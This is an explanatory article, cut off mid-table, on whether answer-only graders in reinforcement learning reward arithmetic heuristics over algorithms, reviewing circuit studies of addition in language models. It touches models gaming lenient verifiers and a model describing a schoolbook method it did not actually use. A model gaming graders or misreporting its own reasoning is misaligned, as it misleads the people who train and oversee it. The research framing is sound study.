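# Does rewarding plausible-looking answers train heuristic shortcuts instead of algorithms?

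## What separates a heuristic from an algorithm, and what does a grader see?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, logic and programming, the grader is often a short program that checks the final answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call this approach the dominant way to scale up reasoning in large language models.

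Such a grader rewards the answer regardless of how the model reached it. The model may have used an algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer for every input in a problem class, of any length, if every step is carried out correctly. Or it may have used a heuristic, a rule tied to a pattern in the input that helps in many cases but guarantees nothing in the rest. When both earn the same reward, training may strengthen the heuristic, and the model may then fail on problems that are longer, harder or posed differently. Researchers have studied this most closely in arithmetic, where nobody disputes the right answer.

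Column addition computes 247 + 385 from right to left. 7 + 5 is 12, which gives a 2 and a carried 1. 4 + 8 plus the carried 1 is 13, which gives a 3 and another carried 1. 2 + 3 plus the carried 1 is 6, so the answer is 632. Mohsenvand (2026) lists the whole procedure as 242 cases in *Sketchpad*, a system that does exact arithmetic with a small neural network. Each case is a pair of cells that each hold a digit or a blank, with or without an incoming carry. The same cases work for numbers of any length.

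Someone in a hurry can reach 632 another way. The last digits, 7 and 5, add to 12, so the sum ends in 2. A rough estimate puts the sum near 630. If that estimate is good to within 5, the sum must be 632, because no other number in that range ends in 2.

The two rules also apply to 247,583,916,204 + 385,416,083,798, whose sum ends in 2 and is about 630 billion. If the estimate has the same relative accuracy as before, which here means within 5 billion, a billion different numbers fit both rules, because neither rule determines the middle digits. Column addition takes twelve steps instead of three and gives 633,000,000,002.

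Other heuristics work less well. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of computer programs, mentions adding digit by digit and ignoring carries, which is correct when no carry occurs. This rule gives the right sum for about 30 percent of random pairs of three-digit numbers and about one in 700 pairs of twelve-digit numbers.

### Four graders for one sum

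Suppose four graders mark answers to 247 + 385. The first accepts only the exact sum, the second checks only the last digit, the third accepts anything within 1 percent of the sum, and the fourth accepts any whole number.

| Answer | A way to get it | Exact match | Last digit only | Within 1 percent | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 632 | column addition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 632 | "ends in 2" and "about 630" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
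| 630 | "about 630" alone | no | no | yes | yes |
| 522 | columns without carries | no | yes | no | yes |
| 417 | a guess | no | no | no | yes |

Exact match accepts one of the 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 999, the 1 percent grader accepts 13, the last-digit grader accepts 100, and the format grader accepts all of them.

Graders in real use combine these elements. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on grading errors, an answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference by string rules, a numeric tolerance or symbolic comparison. The extraction step alone can be lenient. The checker in *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition by language models, removes commas from the reply and then takes whichever run of digits is closest to the true sum. When the true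 sum is 1234, it passes the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999." This does little harm when the checker is only used for measurement, but in training it would reward a model for hedging.

Exact match is the strictest of the four graders, but it still gives both methods the same reward on 247 + 385. It does separate them on the twelve-digit sum, where the two rules leave a billion candidates. The 1 percent grader doesn't, because 630 billion is within half a percent of the correct answer. So the difference in reward depends on both the grader and the training problems. The central question is when a grader fails to separate the two methods, and whether that failure affects what a model learns. It doesn't necessarily, since a model might be rewarded for heuristics on easy problems and still learn the algorithm, for instance if the algorithm is right more often over the whole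 training set.

A model can get the right answer without correctly following the algorithm it was given. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave language models an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it executed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. A grader that checked only the final answer would have rewarded all 90.

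### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers called the general problem shortcut learning before reward training of this kind became common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia.

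Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how widely they work. Some rules fit only the training set, like a memorised list of particular three-digit sums. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same distribution, meaning examples generated by the same process. For instance, "ends in 2, about 630" would do well on new three-digit sums. But a shortcut fails on off-distribution problems, which differ systematically from the training problems in length or form. The intended solution works on those too.

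"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell them apart by position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape would also have worked on the training images, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, and a test with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network used.

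Researchers also call shortcuts spurious correlations or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify these terms, adds that a feature is spurious only relative to a task. A lake in the background is a shortcut when the task is to tell water birds from land birds by their anatomy, but it is relevant evidence when the task is to sort birds by habitat. Similarly, looking only at the last digits of numbers is a poor way to add them but a complete algorithm for deciding whether their sum is even.

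### How a language model answers, and how reward changes it

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens. A token is a chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The network passes all the tokens so far through a stack of layers, in which each position can use information from earlier positions. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

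Column addition runs the other way, from right to left. The third digit of 633,000,000,002 is a 3 instead of a 2 only because 4 + 8 in the last column produces a carry that travels through eight columns to reach it. A model that writes only the answer has to work out that carry inside the network before it writes the third digit. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, lets it work through the columns from the right first. The way numbers are split into tokens can also make addition harder. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and two numbers of different lengths may no longer line up.

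In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. Any internal method that raises the probability of the right digits reduces the prediction error on a sum, whether or not it is an algorithm. The model at the start of the reward training that follows is called the base model, and it may already add with some success.

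Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the stage at which a program does the grading. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, contrasts it with preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge; here the judge is something like a unit test or an exact-match check. In GRPO, a common RLVR method, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
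2. The verifier, another word for the grader, gives each finished response a reward.
3. The training code compares each reward with the average of the group. The difference, suitably scaled, is the response's advantage.
4. The code changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers 247 + 385 four times: 632 by columns, 522 without carries, 632 from the two rules, and 630 from the estimate alone. Exact match gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of rewards decided by coin flip, calculates the advantages for this pattern as 1, −1, 1, −1. The two rules therefore get the same advantage as column addition. Under the last-digit grader, 522 gets the same advantage as the correct answers. Under the format grader, all four responses earn 1, so every advantage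 is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The reward is just as coarse within a response. *ReCo* (2026), which proposes a modification to GRPO, explains that every token gets the same advantage, so a sound step and a lucky guess in the same successful response both become more likely. If the model writes only "632", with no working, the two successful responses are the same string. The update then makes that string more likely through whatever parts of the network contribute to it, with no separate reward for the method.

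### Telling the methods apart

"Heuristic" and "algorithm" are the ends of a scale. A rule for addition that decides each carry by looking one, two or five columns to the right falls somewhere between them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition directly into the weights of two small language models, and in all ten sessions the result was exact on a sealed test with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 30 digits. Yet according to the session reports, each version looks only a limited number of columns to the right, and a run of five to eight consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9 can make it fail. The twelve-digit sum above has a run of eight, but a random test will seldom contain even a run of five. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five begins at any given column about once in 100,000.

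One model may also use several methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple formula described how two models' accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, while Gemini Pro's errors were erratic. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to work digit by digit, its errors fitted the formula too. The paper suggests that the erratic errors may arise because the model uses different algorithms for different lengths.

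Right answers on a finite set of tests can add to the evidence that an ordinary language model uses an algorithm, but they cannot prove it. Barman and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who defined an operation called "quus" that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. Testing can give a guarantee for a restricted machine. Mohsenvand proves that if each step reads only a few cells of an external sheet, a network that passes the finite table of cases is exact at every length. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite test suffices once a step can also read the steps before it, as in a chain of thought. Most of the evidence for algorithms in ordinary language models comes from three tests.

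**Accuracy off-distribution.** Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, an open model, on sums of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6 percent right within that range, 13.6 percent at 31 and 32 digits, and 2.3 percent at 33 and 34. A decline alone would be weak evidence of a heuristic, because an algorithm with occasional errors also becomes less accurate as sums get longer. With one error per hundred columns, about 89 percent of twelve-digit sums and 37 percent of hundred-digit sums come out right. Occasional errors are a much less plausible explanation for a sharp drop just past the training range, though Barman and colleagues caution that the model may also have trouble representing the longer numbers.

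Results also depend on whether the model may write out its work. When Bie and colleagues asked 2025 models for only the answer, most got a noticeable share of 20-digit problems wrong. In Mohsenvand's October 2026 comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol had room for about 32,000 tokens of output and solved 217 of 220 problems, missing only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

An algorithm should still work when the labels in a problem change. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, and the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, fell from 99.81 to 7.51 percent. Models trained for extended reasoning typically lost less accuracy. The result is somewhat ambiguous, because the model also has to keep track of the unfamiliar symbols and could fail at that even if it has learned a procedure for addition. Helff and colleagues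 avoid this problem by renaming after the model has answered. They ask models for a rule that explains why some toy trains go east, and a checker then gives every train a new name and tests the answer. The rule "A train goes east if it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of the eastbound trains does not.

Researchers can also locate the parts of a network that carry out a task (the circuit) and switch some of them off (ablation) to see which answers change. This can distinguish two methods that agree on every answer checked so far. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) uses this kind of evidence to describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer.

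## How do language models do arithmetic internally?

The "bag of heuristics" account comes from experiments on four open language models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* tested the pretrained models without any extra training on arithmetic. The models added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two whole numbers, small enough that each number and each answer fit in one token (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B). They had to produce the answer in a single run of the network, with no written working.

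Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately with thousands of units called neurons. A neuron activates when its input matches a certain pattern, which raises the scores, called logits, of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely answer.

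### From 226 − 68 to single neurons

The study's running example is 226 − 68, which Llama3-8B correctly answers with 158. To find which components of the network were responsible for the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the activity of every component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with the activity recorded from 21 + 17. If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depended on that component.

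Only a few attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, had much effect. Each copied information about one operand or the operator to the last position, where the answer appears. At that position, the MLPs in the second half of the network mattered most. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the network's internal state only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards.

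To check that these components were enough, the researchers replaced the activity of everything else in the network with its average over all arithmetic problems and measured the logit of the right answer. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a fully averaged model scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. This test used only problems that the model gets right.

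Within the MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce the answers. Many of them respond to recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when a number has a certain digit pattern or when the two operands are equal. For 226 − 68, many such neurons are active at once, and each adds a little to the logit of 158, until it is higher than that of any other number.

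The researchers sorted the neurons automatically. They compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that a proposed rule covers, and accepted the rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers made the list of rules by looking at activation patterns by eye, and they acknowledge that this builds human preconceptions into the result.

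Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons that follow a given rule, such as those that respond to an even first operand. They then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and by less on the others. The model still got most of the covered problems right because other rules still supported the answer, and because some neurons stay inactive on problems that their rule should cover. In the other experiment, the researchers listed the rules that apply to an individual problem and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

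The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the failed problems, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. But the rules' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly smaller for the failed problems. The model gets these problems wrong because many small contributions add up to slightly too little, whereas column addition fails at an identifiable step, such as a lost carry.

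To see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, the researchers examined published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons from that set that were already present accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The researchers found no algorithm that the heuristics had replaced, and none that was starting to replace them.

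In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether such neurons depend on how a problem is posed by giving three base Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely by format. Llama-3-8B got 75.4 percent of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9 percent as code and 65.3 percent as word problems. Yet a small set of neurons was important in all three formats.

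When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. However, many of the shared neurons sit in late layers where the answer is already readable, so copying their activity may simply transfer the answer. On average, only 30.6 percent of the neurons fell into exactly the same categories of rule in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably.

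### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) found a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. They built a replacement for the model's MLPs from more interpretable units called features. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

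For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. In the low-precision path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The same two rules give "about 630" and "ends in 2" for 247 + 385.

The last-digit path works like a lookup in a memorised addition table. An entry can cover just one pair of last digits and still be useful in many kinds of text besides written sums. In a list of scientific references, the feature for 6 + 9 contributed to the prediction that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

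When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the diagram for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding emerged separately. A model's later description of its method is therefore weak evidence of the method. A chain of thought is different because the model can use it to produce the answer.

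Lindsey and colleagues report that the tracing technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the examples they present are cases where it worked, and that these examples simplify what the model does.

### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found more regular structure in the same kind of computation. They trained GPT-2-XL, an older pretrained model with 48 layers, on sums of numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.74 percent of new problems right. When they converted the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction, the predictions between layers 20 and 30 were seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer.

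When Zhou and colleagues had a language model add 15 and 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, including the answer, 108. Other layers favoured every number with the right last digit, and most layers favoured numbers close to 108. Plotted over all possible answers, these logits look like waves. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number, and one with period 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. A wave with a period in the hundreds has one broad peak around numbers of the right size. Zhou and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the logits into waves, and found that the short periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The MLPs' logits also contained strong waves with long periods.

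They then filtered out some of the waves. Without the long waves in the MLPs, accuracy fell to 35.89 percent, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so their last digit was still right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.36 percent, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing the long waves from attention or the short waves from the MLPs made little difference. This is good evidence that one part of the mechanism supplies the size of the answer and another supplies the last digit.

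The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums from scratch, it developed no short waves. It got 94.44 percent of sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller model trained from scratch got 53.95 percent right, but 100 percent when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's number representations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three pretrained models represent numbers. They found that nine values describe the representation of a number well: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine of it for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

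cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

A cosine and a sine together give a position on a circle. The circle with period 10 is like a dial with ten marks, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a position. As *a* grows, its position keeps going around the circle, and with the value of *a* as height, the numbers form a helix.

The researchers traced how GPT-J, one of the three models, adds two numbers below 100. The model represents both numbers as helices, and attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy them to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits. This method is called the Clock algorithm because adding a number is like moving a clock's hand forward.

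The researchers ran the model on a problem with a different first number and then inserted the internal state for *a*. This raised the logit of *a* + *b* by up to 8.34. Inserting the nine-value approximation instead raised it by up to 7.21, so the approximation keeps most of the information the model uses.

### The formula for addition on a circle

The clearest example of the Clock algorithm comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Long after it had memorised those, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

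The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights and activity. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), which give two positions on a circle.
2. It combines these into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
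   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113, and exactly one number from 0 to 112 meets that condition.

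With a single frequency *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so a tiny inaccuracy could put it first. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

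### Algorithm or bag of heuristics?

The modular network has learned an algorithm in the sense used here, because it applies one exact formula to every pair, including pairs outside its training set.

Ordinary addition is harder to classify, because the sums don't wrap around. Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 all repeat after 100 numbers, so they can't distinguish 8 from 108. Only the straight-line part of the helix, or a much longer wave, can do that, and the models seem to use these only as estimates. The waves are the exact part of the method, but the answer is right only if the estimate is close enough to select the right peak in their combined support. When it isn't, the last digit should still be right and the error should be a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in 93 percent of GPT-J's errors and in all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

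*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied some of the same models and reached opposite conclusions. Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic about remainders in the first account and a wave with period 10 in the second. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* accepts that Fourier features exist but treats them as one part of a larger set of rules. Its ablation experiments don't show which account is right, since switching off the neurons for "ends in 5" should reduce accuracy on sums that end in 5 under either one.

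The two accounts also differ on whether the rules share an intermediate result. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron responds to its own pattern in the operands, whereas in the Clock algorithm the network first builds a single representation of *a* + *b* that the later neurons all use. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that this representation exists. At some layers of GPT-J, the nine values for *a* + *b* fit the internal state better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

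However, they could not isolate the trigonometric step that should produce it, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods used at once. The representation also influenced the answer less in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98.0 percent of the sums right, than in the other two models. GPT-J, where the evidence for the Clock is most detailed, got 80.5 percent right. That is low for an exact method on numbers below 100, so GPT-J is at best running the algorithm imprecisely.

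Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong patterns. Small networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses found a dense mixture of waves in them and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the analyses' use of waves suited to addition. The network replaces each number with an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the neurons formed clear groups. Researchers who search with a fixed list of rules about ranges, remainders and digit patterns could overlook a method like this.

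### What the choice of tokens changes

Column addition works on separate digits. If 247 is one token, the network receives it as a single symbol and has to learn that the number ends in 7. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* warns that its conclusions might not hold for models that tokenize each digit separately.

Researchers often avoid models that split numbers into several tokens, because single-token answers are easier to analyse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for instance, restricted its arithmetic experiments to a Llama model because Qwen2.5-7B splits most two- and three-digit numbers. This selection favours the models that are least likely to add by columns.

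A method that produces the answer in one step may not extend to longer problems. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an open pretrained model that handles two-number sums well when the result is at most 520. Attention carried the operands to the last position and MLPs combined them. The approximate size of the answer emerged before the exact value. On problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, accuracy was 12 percent or less. In 62 percent of these problems, the researchers could detect at most one of the three numbers reaching the last position. Someone who adds by columns can add a third number by repeating the procedure, but Baeumel and colleagues found no sign that this model could do so.

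Models that use one token per digit add in a way that is closer to column addition. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. Some attention heads handled the two digits in a column, and others handled the carry from the column to its right. Each head focused on only three neighbouring digits, which is too few when a carry travels further.

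In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer digit by digit from the left, so it has to work out each carry in advance. In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. In hundreds, that is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1 into the hundreds column. The model's internal state varied smoothly with this value, and its errors clustered where the value was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model makes a noisy estimate of the value and then rounds it down. When the model wrote a wrong digit, the right one could often still be read from its internal state, and a correction method based on this recovered much of the lost accuracy.

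Estimating and rounding would be an algorithm for sums of any length if it were perfectly precise, but with limited precision it is a heuristic that fails when a value is very close to the threshold for a carry. In 247,583,916,204 + 385,416,083,798, for example, the value that determines the carry into the third column from the left is 1.000000002, just above the threshold of 1. If the last column added up to 9 instead of 12, the value would be 0.999999999 and there would be no carry.

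A model with three-digit tokens could also follow an algorithm for long numbers, adding three digits at a time and carrying between the groups. It would use heuristics to add each group, much as people use a memorised addition table for single digits, but the overall procedure would be general. Experiments with single-token answers can't show whether models do this, because no carry passes from one token to the next.

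### Replacing digits with symbols

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure on the symbol test was part of a larger experiment, in which Yan and colleagues generated 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to 20 digits and ten tables that assign a symbol to each digit. Among models not trained for extended reasoning, those that scored between 73.8 and 99.8 percent with ordinary digits scored 7.5 percent or less with symbols. In one example, 1364 + 2638 became "dieh + aeir". The model added the last column correctly and carried the 1, but in the next column it gave the equivalent of 9 + 1 as 9.

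This failure is unsurprising given the circuit studies. A feature for "ends in 6" depends on how the network represents number tokens, and a letter that stands for 6 in one prompt has no such representation. A bag of heuristics and the Clock algorithm would both fail here unless the model first translated the letters back into digits, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Two of the study's other tests give more direct evidence about the models' method. With ordinary digits, accuracy often fell for numbers of four to six digits and then recovered for eight to ten, whereas the accuracy of a single procedure with occasional errors would decline steadily. Some models also got *A* + *B* right but *B* + *A* wrong in up to 20 percent of pairs. Random errors would cause some of these mismatches, but the Clock formula gives the same result in either order, so frequent mismatches are evidence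 against these models following it precisely.

### The training behind these circuits

Most of these circuits come from pretraining or supervised training, so they do not show what reward training does. In both, the network learns to predict answers already in the data, and no grader scores its own attempts.

| Study | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | pretraining |
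| Naganna and colleagues | three base Llama models | pretraining |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | pretraining |
| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B | pretraining |
| Zhou and colleagues | mainly GPT-2-XL | pretraining, then supervised training on sums |
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | supervised training on modular sums |
| Qiu and colleagues | one-layer transformer | supervised training on arithmetic |
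| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | finished model, stages not compared |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | finished model, stages not compared |

Lindsey and colleagues did not compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit before and after the training that followed pretraining, so their results don't show which stage produced it. The Pythia checkpoints show that heuristics can be in place well before any reward training begins. Rewarding right answers may then select among methods that the base model already has.

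Yan and colleagues compared the behaviour of models trained with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on sums raised accuracy with ordinary digits, but the gain typically did not carry over to symbols. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over somewhat better, though accuracy on ordinary digits was often lower than with supervised training. The comparison did not cover the models' circuits, so it is unclear whether the reward changed how the models add or only how reliably they translate symbols and write out the steps.

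## Why does training find heuristics first?

Pythia-6.9B already relied on heuristics at the earliest checkpoint where it did arithmetic well, before any reward training. Part of the explanation is which cues a network picks up. A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The metal token in the X-ray scans was only moderately predictive of pneumonia but highly available.

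### An easy cue against a reliable one

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could vary a cue's availability and predictiveness separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes and contains two hidden numbers. The sign of one number, the core cue, gives the right class 90 percent of the time. The sign of the other, the shortcut, is right no more often than that. The researchers multiply each number by a factor, spread it across 100 input values and add the two results. A larger factor makes a cue more available without making it more predictive.

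They trained networks on 3,200 such examples and compared the networks' decisions with those of a statistically optimal classifier, which relies on each cue only as much as its predictivity justifies. When both cues were right 90 percent of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. When the shortcut's factor was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and had 64 times the core cue's factor. Networks with more layers were more biased towards the shortcut.

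A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a similar result. Purely linear networks have no bias towards available cues. In networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, the cue with the larger value of *a* × *μ* has more influence, where *a* is the cue's factor and *μ* measures how far apart the cue puts the two classes. *μ* is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 percent of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85 percent of the time, so the less accurate cue would need a factor only about 1.24 times as large to have more influence. This figure is rough because the analysis relies on several approximations.

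Hermann and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the class better.

In arithmetic, the correct algorithm always predicts the right answer, so training can only favor a heuristic because it is easier to learn. The usual way of training language models also gives credit for partly correct answers, which favors heuristics further.

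### Credit for each digit

In pretraining and supervised training, the model receives a separate penalty, or loss, for each token. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. When the model predicts a digit, its input contains the correct earlier digits, even if it would have got them wrong itself. Getting one digit wrong therefore doesn't increase the loss on the others.

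In the example 247 × 385 = 95,095, each digit is one token. Long multiplication computes the answer from right to left, adding the digit products for each place.

| Place | Digit products | Carried in | Running total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×5 = 35 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×5 = 76 | 3 | 79 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×3 + 4×8 + 2×5 = 63 | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| Thousands | 4×3 + 2×8 = 28 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
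| Ten thousands | 2×3 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The last digit depends only on 7 × 5. An estimate is enough to get the first digit, since any value within 5 percent of the right answer starts with 9. The hundreds digit depends on six of the nine digit products, and if the carry is one too small, the 0 becomes a 9.

A model that guesses all five digits evenly has a loss of 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5. If it learns the first and last digits and guesses the other three, its loss falls 40 percent to 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9. It still gets the whole product right only once in 1,000 attempts, so a grader that requires an exact match would give it almost no reward.

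### The middle digits of a product

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this pattern in a one-layer transformer that multiplied two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The columns below run from the first digit of the ten-digit answer to the last. Guessing would get each digit right about 10 percent of the time.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
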